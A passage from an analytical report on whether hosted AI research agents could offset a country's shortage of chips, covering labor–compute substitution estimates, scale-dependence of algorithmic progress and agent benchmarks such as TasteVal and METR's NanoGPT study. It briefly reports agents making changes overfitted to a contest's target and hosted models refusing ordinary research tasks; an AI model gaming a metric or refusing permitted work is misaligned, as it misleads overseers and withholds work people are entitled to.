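If x is fixed, it adds the same amount to every observation, which shifts the line up or down without changing its slope. But labs learned much about predicting large runs from small ones during this decade, including the scaling laws. If x rose as a result, the estimated slope combines its effect with those of prices and training compute.

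Agents could raise x further, which matters most where the estimate of σ looks worst for the country. If σ is zero and labor is plentiful, research grows in direct proportion to the number of experiments, so an agent that doubled x would help as much as doubling the country's chips. In the formula, x has the same effect as the compute multiplier m. Even a σ of zero would therefore rule out only gains from more labor of the same kind, not gains from agents that learn more from small runs than people do. Data that end in 2024 can't show how large those gains are.

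### How good the data are

The employee numbers come from PitchBook, a company that tracks private firms, and they don't separate researchers from product or operations staff. Whitfill and Wu point out that this doesn't matter if researchers' share of the staff stayed constant. That seems unlikely at OpenAI, which went from a nonprofit lab to a company with a mass-market product. The periods they list for the four companies add up to 25 company-years, not 27.

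The wage data come from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. Estimates for the remaining wages draw on job postings, salary websites and news reports, and assume that salary is always 40% of total pay. A reader objected that companies now pay employees mainly in equity, which has become hundreds of times more valuable since 2017.

The data on research compute are the least reliable input. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent three times as much on training compute as on research compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's spending that year implies something closer to nine times as much on research as on training. The press report may have defined training more broadly. By one reader's calculation, its $3 billion figure for training would have paid for about 50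 models the size of GPT-4, so much of that money probably went to experiments.

The same reader found that the paper's method implied about $30 million of research compute for OpenAI, when the company had spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024. The reply was that a constant error of any size doesn't change σ, because it is absorbed into the constant term, as x is. This holds only if the error is unrelated to relative prices over a decade in which the companies changed enormously. Whitfill accepted that such a discrepancy should reduce confidence in the estimates.

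The fixed ratio causes a deeper problem for the second regression. If research compute is always a third of training compute, then K/T, the number of near-frontier experiments, is a third for every lab in every year. The regression is supposed to measure how labs adjust that number, but the number never changes in the data. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that the estimate could be "badly wrong" for this reason. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the fit looks nearly perfect, with an R² of 0.98.

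In the earlier online version, the authors said they would choose the second specification if they had to. They reasoned that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change the coefficient on relative prices, but it changed a great deal. They admitted that this argument was "far from airtight". It is weaker still because they calculated research compute from training compute, so adding training compute to a regression that explains research compute would probably change the coefficient whichever specification was right. The later paper repeats the argument but weighs it against the better data behind the first specification, and doesn't choose between the two.

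Readers also questioned whether labs buy the cheapest mix of researchers and compute. One guessed that Anthropic would get 1.5 times the output from twice as many researchers, but only 1.18 times from twice as many chips. Under the budget rule, it should spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on research compute, but the reader thought it spent only 0.28 times as much. The authors' best figures for OpenAI in 2024, $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, give a ratio of 0.7, which is still far below 2.5. The mismatch may arise because a company can only absorb so many new people at once, gets chips through a partnership rather than at market prices, or buys chips to serve customers later. The authors agreed that such factors could bias the estimate of σ.

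Like the factory studies, both regressions treat all labor as identical, as the authors acknowledged. The regressions therefore leave out part of what a country would gain from agents with abilities its staff lack.

### When better algorithms stretch the chips

The estimate of 0.89 came from the same discussion, in which a reader pointed out that better algorithms also make experiments cheaper, so the effective price of compute fell faster than chip prices did. The authors added this effect to their price series, assuming that algorithms double in efficiency every eight months, and σ dropped from 2.58 to 0.89.

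This correction seems incomplete because it adjusts the price of compute but not the quantity. If algorithms double in efficiency, each unit of effective compute costs half as much, but the lab also has twice as many units. If prices and compute per employee followed steady trends, the two published coefficients imply that adjusting both price and quantity would give a σ of around 1.5. This rough calculation suggests that 0.89 is too low and that raw compute still looks like a substitute for labor after the correction. With a σ of 1.5, the crowded lab would gain 5.7x from ten times the labor.

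In the second specification, better algorithms don't change the number of near-frontier experiments if a lab uses every gain to train a more capable model, because they stretch research compute and training compute equally. But if the lab only wants to reach a fixed level of capability, the final run needs less compute each year, and the same chips can run a growing number of experiments at the relevant scale. The shortage of experiments therefore eases over time for a country pursuing a particular dangerous capability, but not for one trying to keep up with the provider.

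One online post takes this line of thought further and questions whether σ deserves so much attention. The CES function describes how labor and compute combine at one moment. It doesn't include the way that today's discoveries make the same chips and researchers more productive later. The post proposes a model of AI research with constant compute, which can be written as

dA/dt = A^(−b) · (A^c · K)^α · (A^d · L)^λ

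Here A is the stock of ideas, and α and λ measure how strongly research responds to compute and labor. The exponent b measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, c how much existing ideas stretch the chips, and d how much they improve AI researchers. With K and L fixed, this becomes

dA/dt = constant · A^(αc + λd − b)

If the exponent is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even without new chips. The post treats d as the most important unknown. In most fields, discoveries don't make researchers more productive, so there is no historical data from which to estimate d.

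The model is a useful corrective, but σ still matters. The equation has the Cobb–Douglas form, which sets σ to 1. The post acknowledges that a CES function could be used inside the equation instead, and with a low σ, whichever input grew more slowly would again hold back the other. Whitfill worked through a similar model in the discussion and concluded that the distinction between complements and substitutes matters only if efficiency gains are strong enough to sustain an explosion in one input but not in the other.

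A country with hosted research agents gets only part of this loop. Its discoveries can help it do more with its own chips (c), but they don't improve the provider's agents, so d drops out and the exponent is αc − b. The agents improve only when the provider chooses to release better ones. The ceilings in the earlier tables still aren't permanent, because the country's discoveries can raise them through c. At a σ of 0.7, the crowded lab's maximum pace is 0.57, and algorithms that let every experiment run on a tenth of the compute would raise it to 5.7.

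### Tests that could give a better answer

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu's estimate inconclusive, and both are among its nine authors. Cunningham and colleagues say it is unsettled whether the need for experiment compute grows along with training compute, which is the point on which the two regressions differ. Research since then hasn't settled it. In October 2026, Tadepalli wrote that experiment compute "could be" a strong complement to labor, citing the 2025 paper.

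In 2025, Anson Ho and Whitfill argued that researchers had already learned most of what they could from statistics on messy historical data and should run experiments instead. They suggested randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and recording how many improvements each researcher finds. Random budgets would remove the main weakness of the price data, since nobody would have to guess why one lab bought more chips than another. They acknowledged that testing innovations at frontier scale takes as much compute as a frontier training run, and that few organizations have that much.

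Cunningham and colleagues propose three tests, listed here from most to least expensive. A lab could give its teams random amounts of labor and experiment compute. It could run the same test with AI agents in place of people. Or it could ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The managers' answers would determine σ if doubling both inputs doubles research. The gain from doubling labor, G_L, and the gain from doubling compute, G_K, must then satisfy

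G_L^ρ + G_K^ρ = 1 + 2^ρ

But the survey would need very precise answers. If both inputs matter equally at the start, doubling either one alone raises research by 38% at a σ of 0.7 and by 47% at 2.58, and few managers could tell the difference. The survey could at least test whether σ is zero, since doubling one input alone would then add nothing. Asking about ten times as many researchers would work better, because research would rise to 2.4 times its starting level at a σ of 0.7 and 4.6 times at 2.58, but managers have less experience with increases that large.

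No lab appears to have published any of these tests. OpenAI surveyed researchers on how much compute or headcount they would give up to keep their agents, which is a different trade. Forethought's interviews about abundant labor are closer to the managers' survey, but they included no matching question about abundant compute, so estimating σ from the answers requires assuming how much weight compute has.

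Several systems for evaluating AI agents include parts of the second test. Jaffe and Sherburn hold compute fixed and vary whether a human expert or an AI model chooses the experiments and interprets the results. A separate coding agent writes and runs the code. Each run has 40 GPU-hours on a single H100 and at most 120 hours in total. This design isolates the quality of the decisions, so it can measure a compute multiplier, but estimating σ also requires runs with different amounts of compute.

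*RSIGym* (2026) gives a research agent a budget and deducts from it when the agent generates data, trains models or evaluates them. When the budget runs out, even a training run in progress stops. An experimenter can easily change the budget while keeping the rest of the setup the same, to see how the agent's results grow with its resources.

There is also a little evidence that agents can replace some experiments with planning. *PrimeScientist* (2026) describes an agent that spends part of its tokens on planning before it tests a research direction. Across six tasks, it made 112 research attempts, compared with 158 for AutoResearch under the same inference budget, and its results were comparable or better. Planning therefore replaced about 29% of the attempts, but attempts can differ in size, so experiment compute didn't necessarily fall by 29%. The result also covers only one level of substitution,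 so it can't show how quickly planning becomes a worse substitute as an agent cuts its attempts further.

An experiment could combine these pieces to test σ directly. It would give either one agent or ten agents a budget of either 40 or 400 GPU-hours, and compare how much the extra agents speed up research at each budget. Agents and compute are complements if the extra agents help proportionally more with the larger budget, and substitutes if they help proportionally more with the smaller one. If they are substitutes, the country's shortage of chips makes the agents more valuable to it. At $2 per chip-hour, a hundred runs of each of the four combinations would cost about $176,000 in experiment compute, which is little for a provider considering such a deal. Scoring the results would be harder. If the task has a maximum score and the agents get close to it, the extra agents will seem useless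 even when compute isn't limiting them.

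## Whether findings from small experiments hold at large scale

Experiments with budgets of 40 and 400 GPU-hours could show whether agents and compute are substitutes in small trials, but not whether the agents' discoveries would still work in a model that takes tens of thousands of chips to train. This matters to a country with scarce compute because it can run many small trials but few large ones.

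Suppose the provider's largest training run uses 100,000 H100s for 100 days, which is within the range Epoch AI assumes for GPT-4.5. If the provider hosts the agents, the country has about 104,000 chips for experiments. In a year, it could run fewer than four trials as large as that training run, about 38 at a tenth of the size, or 3,800 at a thousandth. Even perfect agents can't learn much from four trials, so their value to the country depends on how much smaller trials reveal about large models. Whitfill and Wu's extrapolation factor describes how much they reveal, and past innovations give some idea of its size.

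### How past innovations did at different scales

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compares more than 200 language models and estimates that algorithms became about 20,000 times as efficient in roughly a decade. It attributes about a fifth of that gain, on a logarithmic scale, to the Transformer, but notes that this share would be too low if the Transformer had also made it easier to use more compute.

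Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments to find the source of the 20,000x gain in training efficiency. They changed one part of a small Transformer at a time, such as its optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training), and measured how much compute the model needed to reach a fixed score. Most changes cut the compute by less than half. Combined with the switch from the LSTM, the leading design before the Transformer, they made training 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7. Adding published estimates for better data and a few other changes brought the total to about 76x, leaving most of the gain unexplained.

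Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. A Transformer without the improvements made since 2017 gained about as much from extra compute as a modern one, so those improvements save a similar share of compute at any scale. The LSTM gained less, needing about 8 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

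The rule for dividing training compute between model size and data also mattered more at larger scale. A 2020 rule, usually named after the researcher Jared Kaplan, allocated too much compute to model size, and the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule corrected this. The table shows the gains extrapolated to a training run of 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations, in line with the trend for notable models in 2023.

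| Change | Efficiency gain | Grows with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352x | Yes |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7x | Yes |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6x | No |
| Total | about 3,360x | |

The total is about 2.1x a year. Cunningham and colleagues summarize the same research as 2.5x a year at frontier scale and 1.5x at small scale. Over three years, algorithms would become 16 times as efficient at 2.5x a year, but only 3.4 times at 1.5x.

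A country with 174,000 chips wouldn't be limited to the slower rate, because "small" here means the scale of an academic lab. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 1.3 × 10²² operations takes about 9,000 chip-hours. The country's experiment chips could in principle complete more than 250 such runs a day.

The country loses part of the gain by training at a tenth of the provider's scale. In Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, each year training compute grows 4.1-fold and a modern Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by about 63%. That implies the advantage grows about 2.2-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. With a tenth of the compute, the total gain in the table would be about 1,500x instead of 3,360x.

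That 63% growth comes from using the same invention in ever larger runs, so it can continue without any new inventions. A lab whose largest run stayed the same size would get none of this growth.

Cunningham and colleagues think this research shows "conclusively" that algorithmic progress has favored large scales. Anson Ho is more cautious in Epoch AI's essay on software progress, pointing out that the LSTM runs used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, so the figures for large models require extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference in how the two designs scale 25% larger or smaller than they had measured, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain, but the exact multipliers were sensitive to that difference. Cunningham and colleagues' own figure for GPT-2, a tiny model by today's standards, also fits poorly with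 slow progress at small scale, because a 700-fold improvement from 2019 to 2026 is about 2.5x a year.

### If better algorithms only help in larger runs

Forecasts often treat AI capability as the product of algorithmic quality and training compute:

C = A · T

Here C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. An appendix to Cunningham and colleagues' paper contrasts this with an extreme case of scale-dependence:

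C = min(A, T) · T

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T, so better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches T. After that, the lab needs more training compute to benefit from further improvements. The table compares the two formulas for a country with T = 1 and a provider with T = 10.

| | C = A·T, with A = 1 | C = A·T, with A = 10 | C = min(A, T)·T, with A = 1 | C = min(A, T)·T, with A = 10 |
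|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country (T = 1) | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Provider (T = 10) | 10 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Capability gap | 10x | 10x | 10x | 100x |

In the extreme case, the country gains nothing from algorithms that are ten times better, while the provider's capability rises from 10 to 100. The country would fall further behind even if it had the provider's best agents and all of its research findings.

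Under the extreme formula, a country with too little training compute also could not reach some dangerous capabilities. Suppose the danger begins at a capability of 10, which the provider reached with A = 1. Under the usual formula, the country could reach that level by improving its algorithms tenfold. Under the extreme formula, it would need training compute of at least √10, or about 3.2, however good its algorithms became.

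The measured dependence on scale is much weaker than in this extreme case. With ten times the training compute, the improvement in algorithms is worth ten times as much in the formula, but only about 2.2 times as much in Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation. A provider that relied on the extreme case would therefore greatly underestimate what the country could gain.

Past algorithmic advances may have depended on scale partly because of what researchers chose to look for. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs found algorithms suited to large runs because their compute kept growing. A lab with no prospect of large runs would have had little reason to develop such algorithms and no way to test them. If compute stopped growing for a long time, or if AI agents had to improve themselves on a fixed number of chips, researchers might turn to making better use of small runs. Academic labs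 already do some of this, and the country could have its hosted research agents work on it too.

Ho suspects that large gains of this kind are hard to find, since otherwise somebody would probably have found them already. Frontier labs have reasons to look, because they also sell small models and pay to train them. But they have never had to prioritize small training runs, so the lack of such discoveries is only moderate evidence that none exist.

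### Improvements that help at any size

In an essay for Epoch AI, Henry Josephson, who worked on the University of Chicago team's review of past advances, describes two kinds of advance. Compute-independent advances help both small and large models, while compute-dependent advances help only when a lab uses a lot of compute and may make small models worse.

Layer normalization, which keeps the signals inside a network in a stable range, is compute-independent. It sped up the much smaller networks of 2016 and is still in use. Multi-query attention is compute-dependent. Like the compact-memory idea in the earlier example, it reduces the memory a model needs for the text it has read. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, so its value became clear only as models grew.

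Josephson's team tested several advances on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Together, layer normalization, a better way of encoding word positions and a faster way of computing attention cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. The team estimated from the literature that the Transformer's gain is 10x to 50x at large scale. Josephson estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the total gain so far.

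That estimate depends almost entirely on one invention, the Transformer. Nearly all the compute-dependent advances the team found were it or its derivatives, and the switch to it from the LSTM also makes up 72% of Gundlach and colleagues' total on a logarithmic scale. The two studies therefore don't provide independent evidence that the next big advance will need scale. Neither study tested reinforcement learning or other training after the first stage, where labs have made much of their recent progress.

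A compute-poor lab could also try to accumulate small gains. Josephson quotes Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, as saying that frontier companies often find gains of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and only occasionally 10x. Thirteen gains of 1.2x would multiply to more than 10x. If the gains overlapped as much as the changes in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments did, the lab would need about 19. The lab could find many of these gains in small runs, and agents can try large numbers of minor changes.

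### Better data

Some of what looks like progress in algorithms comes from better training data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports results from small models trained on combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, with one recipe and one collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. On ten fairly easy tests, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data made training 12 times as efficient, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe made it 3.7 times as efficient. The gains overlap, so switching both made training about 15 times as efficient.

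The 2019 collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 collection was selected from far more of the web, using a classifier trained to pick out the text most likely to improve a model.

A country with few chips could do much of the work of improving training data. An agent can propose a filter, train a small model on the text that passes it, and check the scores. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt noted that many past improvements in data look like something automated researchers could find this way.

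But better data may help large models less, and Patel and Han's largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, about seven hours on one H100. Small models can store little of their training text, so the choice of text matters a great deal. Large models can absorb more text of mixed quality, and strict filtering may leave so little that they have to train on the same text dozens of times. Better-filtered data could therefore favor the country's smaller models, the opposite of what happened with the Transformer. Patel and Han also think better recipes mattered mainly because they made very large runs possible, a benefit their efficiency figures don't measure.

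Ho considers better data and scale-dependence the two most likely explanations for fast progress. To support the data explanation, he cites Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) and the billions that labs now spend on data. He also cites DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger model, BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute, although BERT had to be trained first.

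Ho isn't sure that better data can account for the measured rates of progress, because some studies found very fast progress even though they tried to exclude models trained on other models' outputs. Still, he thinks better data is the more plausible reason capabilities improved in the year before his February 2026 essay, when training compute grew little.

### Predicting large runs from small ones

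Some methods from very small trials spread to larger models. The optimizer Muon came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100s. Agents now enter the contest too. In August 2025 Millidge wrote that Muon was starting to displace AdamW, the standard optimizer. Improvements from the contest have also saved nearly as much in a 1.5-billion-parameter model as in the contest's own 124-million-parameter model.

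Muon's spread shows that developers found it worth using, but not how much of the original saving they got in their own models. Muon is also one of the contest's successes, and the contest's founder doesn't expect some of the other winning changes to work at larger scale. Changes that help only at small scale are common at frontier labs too. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

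Agents can learn to predict whether some findings from small experiments hold at large scale. *AutoLLMResearch* (Guo, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models to choose settings for large training runs from the results of small ones. The agents practiced on stored results from experiments that had taken more than a million GPU-hours, so each practice trial took seconds. They then had one to five attempts to configure larger runs, with models of up to 7 billion parameters or up to 20 billion tokens of text.

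Guo and colleagues scored each agent by how far its best choice fell short of the best known one, from 0 for no shortfall to 1 for the worst result. Training reduced the average shortfall from 0.247 to 0.035. Reusing the best settings from the small runs worked less well, because the best settings change with scale. In one test, an untrained agent chose the highest available learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, because the run used more text. The trained agent had learned that larger models need lower rates and chose a much better value.

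This is encouraging for a country that has enough compute for only a few large runs. But the agents tuned familiar settings and didn't look for new methods. The increase in scale was also modest, for example from 2 billion to 20 billion tokens. A trial at a thousandth of the provider's scale would require extrapolating much further.

The Kaplan rule shows how such an extrapolation can go wrong. According to later research, Kaplan and his colleagues misjudged the best balance partly because their models were small, they left some parameters out of their count, and they used the same warm-up period, in which training starts gently, for every model. A larger cluster would have allowed larger models, but careful agents might have caught the other two problems in small runs.

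Researchers can learn more from small trials if they compare several model sizes. At one small size, the Transformer may look like a moderate improvement on the LSTM. But Gundlach and colleagues saw its advantage grow from 8x to 29x in models with fewer than 30 million parameters, which shows that it will probably matter much more in larger runs. They already knew what to look for, though. A lab that tries hundreds of unfamiliar ideas will find some that seem to improve with scale by chance, so it would still have to test the best ones in larger runs.

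The country could run many of those tests. Josephson argues that frontier labs can spot compute-dependent advances without constant full-size runs, because even their "small" experiments use dozens or hundreds of H100s. He sees this as an advantage for labs with a lot of compute, but the country could run about a thousand trials at once with 100 H100s each.

### Finding an improvement and profiting from it

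A shortage of chips can prevent a country from finding an improvement or from benefiting from one it already knows about. For example, Google researchers published the Transformer design in 2017, so other labs could use it without having to discover it. How much those labs benefited still depended on how much compute they could put into training.

Agents help more with finding improvements than with benefiting from them. If the provider's models have learned from its internal research, they might even suggest methods the provider has already tested at large scale.

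Scarce compute limits how much a country gains from a new invention, which gives some protection to a provider that wants to stay ahead. If the invention scaled like the Transformer, the provider would gain about 2.2 times as much from it as a country with a tenth of the training compute, even if both learned of it on the same day. This is less reassuring if the provider is worried about the country reaching a fixed threshold, because the country would still get nearly half the provider's gain.

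Algorithmic improvements that the country can't use yet may also become valuable later. In the extreme formula, raising A from 1 to 10 leaves the country's capability at 1 while T is 1. If the country then acquires ten times as many chips for training, its capability jumps to 100, compared with 10 if it had never improved its algorithms. A provider that saw no progress from the country's agents could therefore underestimate how much the country would gain from more chips. The jump would be smaller in practice, since the country couldn't have fully tested the algorithms beforehand and some would fail.

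## Whether agents now spend experiment compute better than experts

A country with enough compute for thousands of small trials but only a few large ones depends heavily on whoever decides which to run. In October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn reported that the strongest AI model they tested makes these decisions better than human experts, at least on small problems with quick feedback. Several earlier studies had found that agents waste much of their compute.

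### The TasteVal experiment

TasteVal consists of eight AI research tasks, including selecting training data, training language models and hardening models against adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the tasks from scratch and keep them secret, so no model can have learned the answers in training. They did publish one task they decided not to use. In it, the researcher starts with about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and selects the best 500 million to train a tiny language model. All nine languages count equally toward the score, but the pool holds 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu. The researcher therefore has to decide how often to repeat the Zulu text and how strictly to filter the Chinese.

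The person or model under test describes each experiment in words, and a coding agent, always Anthropic's Opus 4.8, carries it out. The coding agent is not told whether it is working for a person or a model. One automated monitor rejects descriptions so vague that the coding agent would have to make research decisions itself, and another sends back any report that contains suggestions for what to try next.

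Each run's limit of 40 H100-hours covers only the time when the chip is busy, so time spent thinking counts only toward the overall limit of 120 hours.

To set a human baseline, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand and didn't allow AI help with designing experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn then tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, with six runs per task. The comparison is demanding for the models, because their results are averaged over all runs while the human result is the best of about three attempts.

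### How the multiplier is computed

Suppose a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the expert's final solution, after 40 hours, scores 1. If a model reaches a score of 1 after 20 hours, its compute multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If another model takes all 40 hours to reach the score the expert had after 10, its multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn take the geometric mean of these multipliers over runs and tasks. They compare very weak and very strong models with GPT-4 and Opus 5.0 instead of the experts, and then convert the result.

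The method slightly favors whichever side does better, because it counts the weaker side as having used the full 40 hours even if that side found its best solution after 30.

A separate measure, the performance multiplier, compares only final scores, regardless of compute. If the model that reached the expert's score after 20 hours finished with a score of 1.5, its performance multiplier would be 1.5.

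| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69–2.33 | 1.11 |
| Best expert on each task | 1 | | 1 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.59 | 0.33–1.49 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 0.24–1.11 | 0.84 |
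| Kimi K3 | 0.45 | 0.31–0.71 | 0.89 |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.40 | 0.24–0.85 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.21 | 0.12–0.37 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06–0.21 | 0.53 |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.12 | 0.05–0.24 | 0.37 |

Of the models in the table, only Opus 5.5 has an interval entirely above 1. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multiplier often differs by orders of magnitude between them. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any single model's figure. The frontier models' compute multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025, when it began doubling every three months. The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration.

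Opus 5.5 is much faster than the experts but ends up only slightly ahead of them. On average it needs about 17 hours of chip time to match the best expert's final result, and the remaining 23 hours improve its score by only about 14%. A country trying to match what good researchers can already do would therefore save a lot of compute, but it would gain much less if it wanted to go further. The result should worry a provider more if it fears others reaching a fixed threshold than if it only wants to keep its lead.

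### How the models and experts worked

The experts still had some better habits than the agents. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment, which made it harder to abandon an idea halfway. Experts cancelled about five experiments per run, compared with 1.6 for Opus 5.5 and 0.6 for Fable 5.1. Agents could probably save more compute by stopping bad experiments early, since they rarely do so now.

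Jaffe and Sherburn used Fable 5.0 to classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. Most submissions from the better runs combined published methods, and a few changed a published method. The experts' submissions contained no new components either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little to invent one. A country behind the frontier can make a lot of progress by combining known methods well, but these results don't show that agents would help it invent something as important as the Transformer.

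### What the limits mean for a country with few chips

Every TasteVal experiment ran on a single H100, but the country mainly lacks compute for much larger experiments. An agent that chooses small experiments well may still choose badly when it has enough compute for only a few large ones.

The tasks also give unusually clear feedback. Scoring typically takes less than ten minutes, and the validation score is a good guide to the final one. Jaffe and Sherburn made "messy" versions of four tasks, in which the models had no access to the scoring method and had to build their own measure of progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop isn't statistically significant with only four tasks, and the comparison is unfair to the model because the experts had worked with clear scores. But if Opus 5.5 lost the same share, its multiplier would drop from 2.3 to about 1.1. Faster training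 code has a clear measure of success, but a new capability may not, so a country trying to create one could save far less compute.

The multiplier measures time on the same chip, so it doesn't show that an agent could match an expert with fewer chips. An expert who wanted to keep up with Opus 5.5 would need at least 2.3 times as many chips, and perhaps far more, because extra chips only allow more experiments at once, whereas extra time lets a researcher learn from one result before choosing the next experiment. But most of the country's 104,000 experiment chips would work in parallel, and TasteVal doesn't test whether an agent can plan a thousand simultaneous runs better than an expert can. Jaffe and Sherburn think the multiplier for parallel work is probably growing faster than the one they measured.

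Nor did the models choose what to work on, and an efficient series of experiments on the wrong problem saves nothing.

Other findings are more favorable to the country. Opus 5.5's multiplier stays between 2.0 and 2.4 for any budget from 10 to 40 hours, so a team with a quarter of the compute could expect about the same benefit. The multiplier also doesn't count the time chips sit idle while someone thinks. The median model run took 48 hours to use about 40 hours of chip time, while the median expert worked for 67 hours to use the same amount. A country whose chips would otherwise sit idle between experiments would also gain from this reduction in idle time.

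Hosted agents can also refuse tasks. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn left out Fable 5.0 because it refused most of them. A country that relied on these models would have to do the refused experiments with its own researchers or open models.

### Extra thinking in place of chips

Opus 5.0 used the chip more efficiently at higher reasoning settings. Its multiplier was 0.58 at the lowest setting, 0.97 at the medium one and 1.29 at the highest. Jaffe and Sherburn then changed the setup so that the model had to generate at least 200,000 tokens before it could sit idle during an experiment. With this change, it searched the literature more widely, often made numerical predictions of results, and listed conditions for stopping a run. On six of the tasks, the highest ordinary setting needed 1.38 times as much compute as the new setup, but the interval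 runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra reasoning may have made no difference.

The extra thinking raised the total cost per run by 53%, or roughly $140. Using 38% more chip time instead would cost about $38 at the paper's price of $2.50 an hour, plus the cost of some more tokens for the longer run. A lab that can buy chip time at that price would do better to buy it. A country that can't get more chips may have no option but to pay a provider $140 for the extra thinking.

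The compute multiplier for Opus 5.0 rose at every step as the agent did more thinking, so the test doesn't seem to have reached a limit.

### When agents stop being cheaper than people

TasteVal gives people and models the same amount of chip time and compares what they do with it. In July 2026, METR proposed a comparison in dollars, using an agent's "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which people and the agent would improve something by the same amount. The agent would achieve more with a smaller budget, but agents run out of useful ideas sooner, so people would achieve more with a larger one.

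METR measured the horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest in training a small language model quickly. To estimate what human progress costs, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records, which together took about 142 hours and cut training time by 9.8%. Using these interviews and an AI judge's estimates for the other records, METR estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR considers the figure highly uncertain and probably too low, since it leaves out the research that inspired many of the records.

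METR then gave six agents up to $10,000 each, including the cost of chips, and started them from the March 2026 record, a training time of about 86 seconds. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no gains that held up when METR repeated the measurements, so their horizon was zero. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. The table shows how much their horizons depend on the assumed cost of human progress.

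| Human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The contest's maintainer would have accepted only 50–60% of the agents' speedup. He rejected several changes as too closely fitted to the contest's target and described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

For a country with few chips, how the agents spent the money matters more than the horizon. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, so at $2,500 per 1% gain, the agents used around $2,000 of chip time for each 1%. The two contributors set 25 records between them, and each spent about $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records. If the other records gained as much as the six in the interviews, the contributors needed less than $200 of chip time for each 1%. On that assumption, the agents used roughly ten times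 as much experiment compute as these two people for the same progress.

This changes what the horizon means under export controls. Suppose Opus 4.8 spends $3,300, 80% of it on chips, on a gain that would take $3,300 of human labor. If scarce chips are worth three times their market price to the country, the agent's work costs the country about $8,600. The contributors' work would cost about $4,000, because they used so few chips. An agent that costs the same as a person at the provider's prices can therefore cost the country twice as much.

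But METR's setup encouraged waste. The agents could use 32 H100s throughout, and METR expects a better design would use far fewer experiments. The contributors also paid for some of their own chip time, which made them careful. On TasteVal, agents were strictly limited to 40 hours and used them much better, so a country should probably give its agents tight budgets instead of open access to its cluster.

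The models are also out of date. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were less efficient than the best experts on TasteVal, with multipliers of 0.84 and 0.47. Jaffe and Sherburn plotted Opus 5.5's results against total spending on four of their tasks. It did better than the experts for less money throughout, so there was no expenditure horizon within the budgets they observed. Its average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

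### Agents in the NanoGPT contest

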